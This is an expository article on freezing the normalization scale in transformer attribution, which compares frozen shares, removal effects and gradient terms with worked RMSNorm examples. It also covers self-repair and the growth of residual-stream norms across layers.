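# Freezing the normalization scale in transformer attribution, and when it fails

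## The normalization step and what it means to freeze its scale

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represent each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Before almost every step of computation, a transformer divides this vector by a measure of its size. In interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, freezing the normalization scale means treating this divisor as a fixed number, even though it would change if the vector changed. Researchers can then write the model's output as a sum with one term for each of the model's parts.

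### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that researchers often use for this kind of work, each vector has 768 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which several attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector.

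The name for this running vector is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The sum can go finer than layers. The usual description of attention stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one output matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a sum of separate head outputs. So the final vector for a token is

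$$x = \sum_i c_i$$

where each $c_i$ is the output of one component, such as a head, an MLP or a single neuron, and the embedding counts as a component too.

The model predicts the next token from $x$. The unembedding matrix has one column $U_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and multiplying the vector by that column gives a score called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If nothing stood between the stream and the unembedding, attribution would be easy. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write it this way:

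$$\text{logit}_w = x \cdot U_w = \sum_i c_i \cdot U_w$$

Each term is the amount that one component adds to the score of $w$. This equation leaves out the final normalization that a real model applies.

Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalize a copy of the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, and once more just before the unembedding. The stream itself stays a plain sum. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so it normalizes each token's vector 25 times. Some older models, such as BERT, are "post-norm", meaning they add each component's output to the stream and then normalize the result, which rescales the stream itself at every step.

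### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two versions of the operation are common. LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - \mu(x))^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors of weights that the model learned in training, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and usually has no $\beta$:

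$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \rho(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

The normalization scale is the divisor: the standard deviation $\sigma$ in LayerNorm, the root mean square $\rho$ in RMSNorm.

Almost everything in these formulas is linear, meaning that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding up. Subtracting the mean looks like an exception, because the mean depends on the vector, but it is a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the matrix out. It has $(n-1)/n$ on the diagonal and $-1/n$ everywhere else. Geometrically, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the subtraction just zeroes out one dimension of the space, the direction in which all entries are equal. Multiplying by $\gamma$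 is a second fixed matrix, with the weights along its diagonal. Calling the product of the two $L$, LayerNorm becomes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, L x + \beta$$

Since $L$ and $\beta$ are the same for every token, interpretability software often folds them into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$.

That factor is not linear. If $x$ doubles, $Lx$ doubles and so does $\sigma(x)$ (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the normalized vector does not change, whereas the output of a linear function would double.

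This blocks attribution because a component's share of the normalized vector depends on every other component. Take RMSNorm with two entries and no learned weights. One component outputs $(1, 7)$, whose root mean square is 5, so on its own it normalizes to $(0.2, 1.4)$. Now a second component adds $(6, 10)$. The total is $(7, 17)$, its root mean square is 13, and the first component's share shrinks to about $(0.08, 0.54)$ although its output is exactly what it was. Normalizing the two parts separately and adding the results doesn't help either: that gives about $(0.93, 2.61)$, while the true normalized total is $(0.54, 1.31)$. The general reason is visible in the square of the scale,

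$$\rho(x)^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_j c_i \cdot c_j$$

Without $\epsilon$, the squared normalization scale contains a product for every pair of components. A real model has hundreds of heads and MLPs, or many thousands of neurons, and every one of them affects the single number that divides them all.

### Holding the scale constant

The way out is to divide every part by the scale of the whole. In the example, dividing both components by 13 gives $(0.08, 0.54)$ and $(0.46, 0.77)$, and these do add up to $(0.54, 1.31)$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, call the general version the "distributive law" of layer normalization. For an input $y = \sum_j y_j$ it reads

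$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The decomposition is exact. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the numerator splits into one piece per part, each centred by its own mean. The denominator is a single number that all the pieces share, so each piece can be divided by it separately.

Putting the final normalization back into the logit equation then gives

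$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(L c_i) \cdot U_w + \beta \cdot U_w$$

The last term does not belong to any component, so Kobayashi and colleagues drop $\beta$ from their analysis. However, the contributions add up to the logit only if we include that term as a separate entry.

The equation is an identity about one token in one prompt. Its $\sigma(x)$ is the scale of the complete vector. The identity doesn't determine what the logit would have been if a component had been missing, because $\sigma$ would have been different too.

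All the parts that go into one normalization share one divisor, so their sizes relative to each other don't depend on it. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. Their "mixing ratio" is the length of the contribution from other tokens, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the token's own contribution. In BERT-base, the average ratio is 97.1% when calculated from the attention weights alone, 85.2% when calculated from the vectors that attention actually moves, 22.3% when the residual stream is also counted, and 18.8% when LayerNorm is included too. The scale appears in every term of that last ratio and cancels, so the drop from 22.3% to 18.8% comes entirely from the centring and the learned weights $\gamma$.

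Comparisons between different tokens or layers don't have this protection, because each token has its own scale at each normalization. Elhage and colleagues split a transformer's output into paths, which are chains of components that lead from an input token to a logit. Dividing by a scalar commutes with the other operations along a path, so they treat each normalization as a variable reweighting of all the paths through it. They note that this makes it harder to compare paths that pass through different sets of layers.

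### Three practices under one name

Researchers use "freezing" for at least three different procedures.

The most common way to freeze the scale is to reuse its recorded value in a forward calculation. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the scale for every token at every normalization, and then divides components by the saved values. Direct logit attribution works this way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a component's output, passed through the final LayerNorm with its cached scale and multiplied by the unembedding. Because the model itself computed the saved scale, the full set of components still gives the original logits. But if the researcher edits the computation, for example by removing a head, and keeps the recorded scale, the result differs from that of a model that recomputes the scale after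 the edit.

A researcher can also block the gradient through the scale. Gradient methods estimate importance from derivatives, which the software computes in a backward pass from the output towards the input. Automatic differentiation libraries let the user mark a quantity as constant for this purpose (in PyTorch the operation is called `detach`). Applied to the scale, the mark changes nothing in the forward pass, so the model's output is again the same. It changes the derivative. With the scale blocked, the gradient of a logit with respect to the final residual stream is just

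$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, L^{\top} U_w$$

while the full derivative has a further term for the way $\sigma$ responds to $x$. Multiplying the blocked gradient by a component's output $c_i$ gives exactly the component's term in the logit sum above. At the final normalization, then, a blocked backward pass and a forward calculation with the recorded scale are two ways of getting the same number.

Replacing every token's scale with one constant, the mean scale over a dataset, is a much bigger intervention. The normalization becomes fully linear, much like batch normalization, which uses fixed estimates of mean and variance after training. But the constant differs from the actual scale of nearly every token. A token whose scale is twice the average comes out of the normalization twice as large as it should (apart from $\beta$), so the attention heads and MLPs that follow receive inputs of a size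 that never occurred in training.

Baroni and colleagues found that making this replacement everywhere at once in GPT-2 models "irreparably breaks" their performance, so they removed the normalizations gradually. They replaced one, trained the model until the loss settled, and went on to the next, starting with those before the MLPs, then those before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. For GPT-2 Small this took 300 training steps. The finished model had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, against 3.01 for a control model trained for the same number of steps with its normalization intact. The increase is small, and the finished model is useful for research. But its weights are new, so studying it teaches us about the original only to the extent that the two work alike inside, and Baroni and colleagues themselves advise caution on that point.

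Using a recorded scale or blocking the gradient leaves the model's output on the prompt unchanged, but using a dataset average changes it. Papers that mention "frozen LayerNorm" don't always make clear which method they mean, so it's worth checking before comparing their numbers.

### Where the practice came from

The idea has two origins from around the same time. One is the "norm-based analysis" that Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020. Until then, many researchers had treated attention weights as a measure of how much one token influences another. Norm-based analysis measures the length of the vector that attention moves, since a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. The 2021 paper used the distributive law to extend this analysis to the residual connection and LayerNorm. In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues adopted the decomposition but scored each part by how close it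 is to the total, partly because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate a vector's length.

Both studies analyzed BERT-type post-norm models one block at a time. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) extended the method to pre-norm language models such as GPT-2. In half a sentence of their appendix, they treat $\sigma$ as a constant, which makes LayerNorm a constant affine transformation (multiplication by a fixed matrix, plus a fixed vector). This let them trace logits back to input tokens. For example, after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and their method attributes this mainly to the word "report", the head of the subject.

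The other source of this approach is the work of Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who were reverse engineering small networks. They ignore layer normalization in their main text on the grounds that it merges into the adjacent weights, up to a variable scaling. They give the argument about linear parts and reweighted paths in an appendix.

By 2024, freezing the scale was routine. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello, to trace each of its internal features back to earlier ones. In their appendix, they treat the standard deviation of the input as a constant rather than a function of the input, which makes LayerNorm linear "without changing the computational result", and they add that others already apply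 this widely in direct logit attribution. They also say that the modified LayerNorm serves to "estimate the impact of each component", and a footnote in the main text says that LayerNorm "can be approximated as a linear operation". Both descriptions are correct. The parts sum exactly to the original result, but if a part's impact means what would happen without it, the method only estimates that impact.

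Baroni and colleagues describe treating the scale as constant as the most common way of handling LayerNorm in mechanistic interpretability. They cite examples from work on sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's activations into simpler features) and on individual attention heads.

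## Three questions an attribution can answer, with a worked example

A researcher who asks how much an attention head matters to a logit could be asking how much of the logit came from the head, how much the logit would change without the head, or how the logit would respond if the head's output grew slightly. In a purely linear network, all three answers are the same number. In a transformer they differ, because changing the head's output also changes the normalization scale that divides everything else.

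Let $r$ be the vector that enters the final normalization, $s$ its scale, and $u$ the readout, meaning the vector whose dot product with the normalized stream gives the number of interest. For a single logit, $u$ is the token's column of the unembedding. For a logit difference (one candidate token's logit minus another's), it is the difference between two columns. With the learned weights folded into $u$ and the bias $\beta$ set aside, the output is $u \cdot r / s$. A component $c$ then has three numbers attached to it:

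- Its frozen share is $u \cdot c / s$, the amount it supplies to the actual output. At the final normalization this is direct logit attribution.
- Its removal effect is $u \cdot r / s - u \cdot (r-c)/s'$, where $s'$ is the scale recomputed from what is left, $r - c$.
- Its gradient term is the dot product of $c$ with the gradient of the output with respect to $r$, including the gradient through the scale. It gives the output's response to a small proportional change in $c$, scaled up to the whole of $c$.

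The literature uses "direct effect" for two different quantities. Baroni and colleagues use it for the removal effect at the final normalization, which is how the rest of this text uses it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses it for the frozen share.

### The example

Take RMSNorm on vectors with four entries, with no learned weights and no $\epsilon$. Two components make up the stream, $a = (3,0,0,0)$ and $b = (0,4,0,0)$, so $r = (3,4,0,0)$. The readout is $u = (1,1,0,0)$. The scale and the output are

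$$s = \sqrt{\frac{9+16}{4}} = 2.5, \qquad \frac{u \cdot r}{s} = \frac{7}{2.5} = 2.8$$

The frozen shares are $3/2.5 = 1.2$ for $a$ and $4/2.5 = 1.6$ for $b$, and they add up to 2.8.

Removing $a$ leaves $(0,4,0,0)$, whose scale is 2, so the output falls by 0.8 to $4/2 = 2$. Removing $b$ leaves $(3,0,0,0)$, whose scale is 1.5, so the output is again $3/1.5 = 2$. The two removals have equal effects even though $b$ is longer than $a$, because each component on its own normalizes to a vector of length 2, whatever its original length.

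Making $b$ one percent longer raises the numerator from 7 to 7.04, an increase of 0.57%, but it raises the scale by 0.64%, so the output drops from 2.8 to about 2.798. The gradient term for $b$ extends this rate of change to the whole of $b$, which gives $-0.192$. For $a$, the gradient term is $+0.192$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen share | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Removal effect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
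| Gradient term | 0.192 | −0.192 | 0 |

By frozen share $b$ matters more, by removal effect the two tie, and by gradient term $b$ works against the output. Multiplying $b$ by a number $t$ shows how all of this can be true at once. The output is then

$$\frac{2(3+4t)}{\sqrt{9+16t^2}}$$

This is 2 when $b$ is absent ($t=0$), rises to about 2.83 at $t=0.75$, and falls to 2.8 at $t=1$. The removal effect compares the two ends of the curve. The gradient is the slope at $t=1$, which is past the peak. The frozen share comes from a straight line that leaves out the curve's bend.

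The example also shows that a gradient can give the wrong sign for the effect of removing a component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's contribution as the change in the model's behaviour when they replace its activation with one from another prompt. They use the gradient as a first-order estimate of that change because it takes little compute. If the replacement for $b$ were zero, the estimated change in the output would be $+0.192$, but the actual change would be $-0.8$.

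### The gap between the frozen share and the removal effect

The difference between the first two rows of the table has a simple formula. Start from the removal effect and split $r$ into $c$ and the rest:

$$\frac{u \cdot r}{s} - \frac{u \cdot (r-c)}{s'} = \frac{u \cdot c}{s} + \frac{u \cdot (r-c)}{s} - \frac{u \cdot (r-c)}{s'}$$

The first term on the right is the frozen share. Moving the other two to the left gives

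$$\text{frozen share} - \text{removal effect} = u \cdot (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s'} - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

For $a$, the rest is $b$, so the gap is $4 \times (1/2 - 1/2.5) = 0.4$, which matches $1.2 - 0.8$. For $b$, the rest is $a$, so the gap is $3 \times (1/1.5 - 1/2.5) = 0.8$, which matches $1.6 - 0.8$.

The gap is the rescaling effect of $a$, which is how much adding $a$ reduces $b$'s contribution to the output. Without $a$, the scale is 2 and $b$ contributes 2. Adding $a$ raises the scale to 2.5, and $b$ then contributes only 1.6. So $a$ contributes 1.2 directly but reduces $b$'s contribution by 0.4, for a net effect of 0.8.

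Rushing and Nanda derive the same relation for the more general case in which a new output replaces the old one. In their notation, with $S$ and $S'$ for the scales before and after,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's frozen share, measured with the old scale. Removing $a$ makes $\Delta\text{DE} = -1.2$ and $S/S' = 1.25$, so the logit changes by $0.25 \times 2.8 - 1.25 \times 1.2 = -0.8$, as before. They derived it to explain part of "self-repair", the finding that a model's output often changes less than expected when someone ablates a head (removes or replaces its output). Even a head with nothing after it except the final normalization can appear to be repaired, because the normalization amplifies everything else.

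The formula does not contain $u \cdot c$, so the size of the error depends on what the rest of the stream contributes and how much $c$ changes the scale. A component with a small frozen share can therefore have a large error. Suppose a third component $(0,0,12,0)$ joins the example. It is orthogonal to the readout direction, so its frozen share is zero. But it raises the scale from 2.5 to 6.5, which lowers the output from 2.8 to about 1.08. Its removal effect is about $-1.72$, all of it from rescaling.

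The gap equals $(s/s' - 1)$ times the summed frozen shares of everything except $c$, so even a modest change in scale can matter when the other components contribute a lot. Rushing and Nanda give the example of two tokens whose logits differ by 10. If ablating a head makes the old scale 1.02 times the new one, the first term of their equation alone changes that difference by 0.2. They add that heads with a frozen share above 1 already count as significant in many models, so a 2% change in the scale isn't negligible.

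The direction of the error isn't fixed either. If removing $c$ lowers the scale and the rest of the stream pushes the output up, the frozen share exceeds the removal effect, as in the example. If the readout is instead $(1,-1,0,0)$, $b$ pushes the output down. The output is then $-0.4$, and the frozen share of $a$ is still 1.2. Removing $a$ lowers the output to $-2$, because the smaller scale also makes $b$'s negative contribution larger. The removal effect of $a$ is therefore 1.6, which is larger than its frozen share.

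How much the scale moves depends on the length of $c$ and its overlap with the rest of the stream:

$$s^2 - s'^2 = \frac{\|c\|^2 + 2\,c \cdot (r-c)}{n}$$

If $c$ points in broadly the same direction as the rest, both terms are positive and removing it shrinks the scale. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this usually happens with heads that strongly promote the correct token, since other components are probably promoting it too. Removing a component that opposes the rest strongly enough makes the stream longer and so increases the scale.

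For a raw logit, the gap also depends on any amount shared by all the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but a rescaling multiplies that number along with everything else. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit before measuring. Using a logit difference also avoids it, because the shared amount cancels.

### The gradient through the scale

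To find the gradient term exactly, differentiate each entry of the normalized vector, $r_i/s$, with respect to each entry of the input. Since $s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k r_k^2$ (plus $\epsilon$, if there is one), the scale responds to entry $j$ at the rate $\partial s/\partial r_j = r_j/(ns)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\left(\frac{r_i}{s}\right) = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{s} - \frac{r_i}{s^2}\cdot\frac{r_j}{ns}$$

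where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Without $\epsilon$, $ns^2$ is the squared length of $r$. Writing $\hat r = r/\|r\|$ for the unit vector along $r$, the full table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, is

$$J = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \hat r \hat r^{\top}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of any vector that lies along $r$ and keeps the part perpendicular to $r$. In the example, $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $\hat r \cdot u = 1.4$, so the projection turns $u$ into $(0.16, -0.12, 0, 0)$. Dividing by 2.5 gives a gradient of $(0.064, -0.048, 0, 0)$. Its dot products with $a$ and $b$ are 0.192 and $-0.192$.

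LayerNorm has the same structure with one more projection:

$$J_{\text{LN}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \hat r_c \hat r_c^{\top}\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_c$ is the unit vector along the centred stream and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. The extra projection comes from subtracting the mean. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives an equivalent formula by adding the input's direct effect on the output to its effects through the mean and through the standard deviation. If a model has learned weights $\gamma$, they multiply the rows of either Jacobian.

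*Transforming Rank* (2026), a study of how gradients behave in deep networks, compares these Jacobians with the one for a frozen scale. Freezing the scale reduces the RMSNorm Jacobian to $\frac{1}{s}I$, which keeps the division by $s$ but drops the projection. A frozen LayerNorm keeps the projection for the mean and loses the one along the stream. The two gradients therefore differ only in that the gradient through the scale removes the component along the stream.

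Written out for a component, the deletion has an intuitive form:

$$\text{gradient term} = \frac{u \cdot c}{s} - \frac{u \cdot r}{s}\cdot\frac{r \cdot c}{\|r\|^2}$$

The first part is the frozen share. The second subtracts a fraction of the output equal to $c$'s share of the stream's squared length. When the output is positive, a component's gradient term is therefore positive if its share of the output exceeds its share of the squared length. In the example, $b$ accounts for $16/25 = 64\%$ of the squared length but only 57% of the output, so its gradient term is negative.

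The frozen share can be a poor estimate of the removal effect even when a component is small and barely moves the scale. Suppose we cut $b$ into a hundred equal pieces and remove one. The piece's frozen share is 0.016, but removing it raises the output by about 0.0019, so its removal effect is about $-0.0019$. The change in scale is tiny, but so is the piece's own contribution, and the ratio between them does not improve as the piece shrinks. For small components, the removal effect approaches the gradient term because the output curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. The frozen share generally does not, and the proportional gap between them depends on the angles between $u$, $r$ and $c$.

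Some derivations switch from one quantity to another in a single step. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) first approximates a head's effect on a logit with the Jacobian of the final normalization, then replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix. This removes both the projection and the division by $s$, leaving $u \cdot c$, which is the frozen share multiplied by $s$. For a single token, ranking components by $u \cdot c$ gives the same order as ranking them by frozen share, but the order and signs can differ from those of the gradient terms the derivation started with.

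### Why the gradient terms add up to zero

The gradient terms in the table cancel exactly. This is a general property of normalization. Since the projection deletes everything along $r$, applying it to $r$ itself leaves nothing:

$$J r = \frac{1}{s}\left(r - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot r)\right) = 0$$

You can also see this without calculus. Doubling the input leaves the normalized vector unchanged, and *DyLLM* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, briefly proves the same for any positive multiple. Since scaling the whole stream has no effect, the responses to scaling each of its parts must sum to zero. *Chaos in reason* (2026) says the same projection removes the radial component of any perturbation, which is the part that only changes the vector's length.

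The property holds for any readout, including a logit difference or the training loss, as long as the output depends on $r$ only through the normalization. The gradient terms of all components therefore sum to zero at a transformer's final normalization, however large the logit is. At an earlier normalization in a pre-norm model, the stream also bypasses the normalization, so only the part of the gradient that passes through the normalization sums to zero.

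With the stabilizing constant $\epsilon$ included, the total isn't quite zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that multiplying gradients by inputs and adding them up leaves a fraction

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

of the total that was there on the output side of LayerNorm. For a stream with a squared scale of 6.25, an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 and an output of 2.8, what survives is about 0.0000045. Ali and colleagues call this a "relevance collapse". They object to it because they want the scores to add up to the output, a requirement known as conservation, and they restore it by holding the scale constant in the backward pass.

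Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) report a result in *Observable Propagation* that appears to contradict this. They traced logit differences back through a model to find the directions in the stream that produce them, once with the gradient through LayerNorm and once ignoring LayerNorm. The two sets of directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. They also proved that for a random readout in $n$ dimensions, the expected angle between the two directions is less than $2\arccos\sqrt{1 - 1/(n-1)}$, which is about 4 degrees for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. The angle in the four-dimensional example is 82 degrees, so the example is unrealistic in this respect.

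The cancellation, however, is exact in any number of dimensions. Deleting one direction out of 768 barely changes the readout's direction, but the stream lies along the deleted direction, and the whole logit comes from the overlap between the readout and the stream. For a single RMSNorm, a similarity of 0.998 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.06 between $u$ and $r$. With 768 entries, that small overlap is enough for a logit about 1.75 times the length of $u$. Dunefsky and Cohan's result therefore supports ignoring LayerNorm when finding which direction the model reads, but not when measuring how much each component contributed.

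### Is the rescaling part of a component's effect?

Baroni and colleagues treat the removal effect as the quantity of interest and direct logit attribution as an approximation to it. In GPT-2 Small, the approximation was off by about half on average. Kramár and colleagues likewise define a component's contribution by what happens when its activation changes and the rest of the model runs with that change. The argument for this standard is that anyone can test the answer by running the model. A model without $a$ would divide $b$ by 2, so claims about what that model does should not be based on dividing by 2.5.

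Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, see the rescaling as a confound. They describe normalization as a "zero-sum dynamic" in which all the other components shrink when one grows, and grow to compensate when an ablation removes one. In their view, both ablations and ordinary gradients therefore underestimate components that matter, so they hold the scale constant in the backward pass.

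An extreme version of the example supports their case. Let $b$ be $(0,400,0,0)$. The output is about 2.015, and $b$ supplies over 99% of it. Yet removing $b$ lowers the output by only 0.015, because the normalization then scales up $a$'s contribution from almost nothing to 2. It would be odd to conclude from this small drop that $b$ had little to do with the output.

Individual removal effects also need not add up to the effect of removing components together. Edin and colleagues explain a similar interaction inside attention with an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal, so the prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, and each soldier looks innocent when considered alone. In the worked example, removing $a$ or $b$ alone lowers the output by 0.8, but removing both lowers it by the full 2.8 (with $\epsilon$ in place, a stream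 of zeros normalizes to zeros). The two individual effects sum to 1.6, and the frozen shares account for the remaining 1.2. The frozen shares also stay consistent when the components are regrouped. The shares of the hundred pieces of $b$ sum to 1.6, the same as the share of $b$ as a whole, whereas the pieces' individual removal effects sum to about $-0.19$ and the removal effect of $b$ as a whole is 0.8.

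Rescaling hides a component's importance only when the rest of the stream supports the same output. With the readout $(1,-1,0,0)$, rescaling made removing $a$ look more damaging. A frozen scale can also hide a component's effect. The component $(0,0,12,0)$ lowered the output by more than half but got a frozen share of zero. If a trained model contains components that work this way, treating the rescaling as noise means missing what they do.

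Rushing and Nanda are more hesitant than either camp. They write that if a component has a large frozen share but the model fully compensates for its absence, its "true effect" becomes unclear. They first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but later concluded that the part due to LayerNorm looks like a side effect of ablations changing the length of the stream. Their suggestions include avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length most, and freezing LayerNorm during ablations.

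Freezing the scale prevents the other components from being amplified, but the normalized output no longer has its usual size. After $a$ is removed, the frozen calculation outputs $b/2.5 = (0,1.6,0,0)$, whose root mean square is 0.8. A working RMSNorm without learned weights always produces a root mean square of 1. This difference matters little at the final normalization, since only the linear unembedding follows. Earlier in the network, the next attention head or MLP receives an input of a size it doesn't normally receive, as it does with a dataset-average scale.

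The removal effect is also partly arbitrary, because removing a component means choosing a value to replace its activation. Kramár and colleagues use only activations that occur on some other prompt, so their main definition excludes zeros and averages. So although anyone can test a removal effect, it isn't unique. Both sides have their arithmetic right. They disagree about whether changing the contributions of other components counts as something a component does, and the answer depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

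### Matching the quantity to the question

Explaining where an actual logit came from requires frozen shares, because they are the only ones of the three that add up to it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses them to split the correct token's logit among the embedding and the attention and feedforward parts of small models. To answer the separate question of what the models need to do their tasks, the study replaces each part's output with its average, reruns the model and measures accuracy.

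Someone who plans to prune or disable a head in a deployed model needs the removal effect with a recomputed scale, because the edited model will recompute it. The gradient through the scale is right for small adjustments, such as a single training step or a slight strengthening of one feature. It can also quickly screen many components before a proper removal test, but it may give a component like $b$ the wrong sign.

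Freezing the scale is useful in an ablation meant to isolate one route through the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally copy a name into the answer. Disabling those heads also changes the scales, so part of a backup head's apparent growth could be amplification. The study therefore recorded the scales from the intact run and replayed them during the ablation. The known backups kept 81% of their growth, which suggests that about a fifth of it had come from rescaling. They also became easier to distinguish from other heads. The AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup, rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Recomputed scales would have been the right choice for measuring how well the model copes with losing the disabled heads, since amplification is part of how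 it copes.

The choice sometimes makes little difference. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) multiplied neurons' outputs by the unembedding to see which tokens they promote, then measured the neurons' direct effects by patching the paths from them to the logits. The two methods gave essentially identical patterns that differed only in magnitude. Matching patterns are enough to identify which tokens a neuron promotes, but not to determine how much of a logit would disappear without that neuron.

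At the final normalization, researchers can usually check whether the choice matters. One forward pass that records $r$ and the output of each component provides everything the three formulas require. The new scale is given by $s'^2 = s^2 - (2\,r \cdot c - \|c\|^2)/n$ (with centred vectors for LayerNorm), so researchers can compute the frozen share, the removal effect and the gap between them for every component without running the model again.

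## How much the scale varies across layers, tokens and prompts

A frozen scale is wrong to the extent that it differs from the scale the model would otherwise use. To judge how large that difference can be, we need to know how the scale varies across layers, tokens, and the two prompts of an experiment. We can measure this variation using only forward passes of the unmodified model.

### Measuring the scale before freezing it

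The first step is to run the model on a few hundred passages of the kind of text the study will use, saving the divisor of every normalization for every token. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, has 97 divisors per token. Many papers report the length, or norm, of the residual stream instead of this divisor, or scale. For RMSNorm, and for LayerNorm after the mean is subtracted, the length is $\sqrt{n}$ times the scale (ignoring $\epsilon$), where $n$ is the number of entries in the vector. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, so the factor is 40. Because this factor is constant, percentage differences in length and scale are the same. Some papers report variance, which is the square of the scale, so a fourfold difference in variance is a twofold difference in scale.

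First tokens, end-of-text markers and padding need their own summary, because their norms can be many times larger than those of ordinary tokens. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, nine with a scale of 1 and the first with a scale of 10. The mean is 1.9, which isn't the scale of any token, and the standard deviation is 2.7, although the nine ordinary tokens all have the same scale.

The usual measure of how much the scale varies across ordinary tokens at one normalization is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scale divided by its mean. A coefficient of 0.05 means that a typical token's scale is about 5% away from the mean. It is a poor measure of rare extremes, so the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are also useful. The change in the median from one layer to the next gives the growth with depth.

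For two paired prompts, the useful number is the ratio

$$q = \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

at each normalization and each pair of matching tokens. Averaging $q$ over many pairs can hide the problem, since ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 average to 1. The largest departures from 1 are more informative.

### Growth with depth

The residual stream's norm usually grows as it passes through a model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and found that the norm of each token's vector grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, a total factor of about 4.9. They left out the first token, which follows a different curve. Most of the other models they tested also showed exponential growth over long stretches of layers, and in GPT-2 Small the growth was faster than exponential.

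Exponential growth in the scale requires layer outputs that grow in proportion to the stream. A layer cannot get this growth from the length of its input, because normalization has removed that information. If every layer added a vector of the same fixed length at right angles to the stream, the squared length of the stream would rise in equal steps, so the scale would grow with the square root of the number of layers. If these vectors all pointed along the stream, the scale would grow linearly. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the linear case as roughly what can happen early in training.

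Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways later layers could produce larger outputs from normalized inputs. Those layers could have larger weights, or some property of the stream that survives normalization, such as the number of features in it, could lead to larger outputs. They found evidence for larger weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads copy grew at about the same rate as the attention output. When they fed random normalized vectors to the MLPs, the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. However, random vectors produced much larger outputs than real ones did, and Heimersheim and Turner say they haven't fully understood the mechanism.

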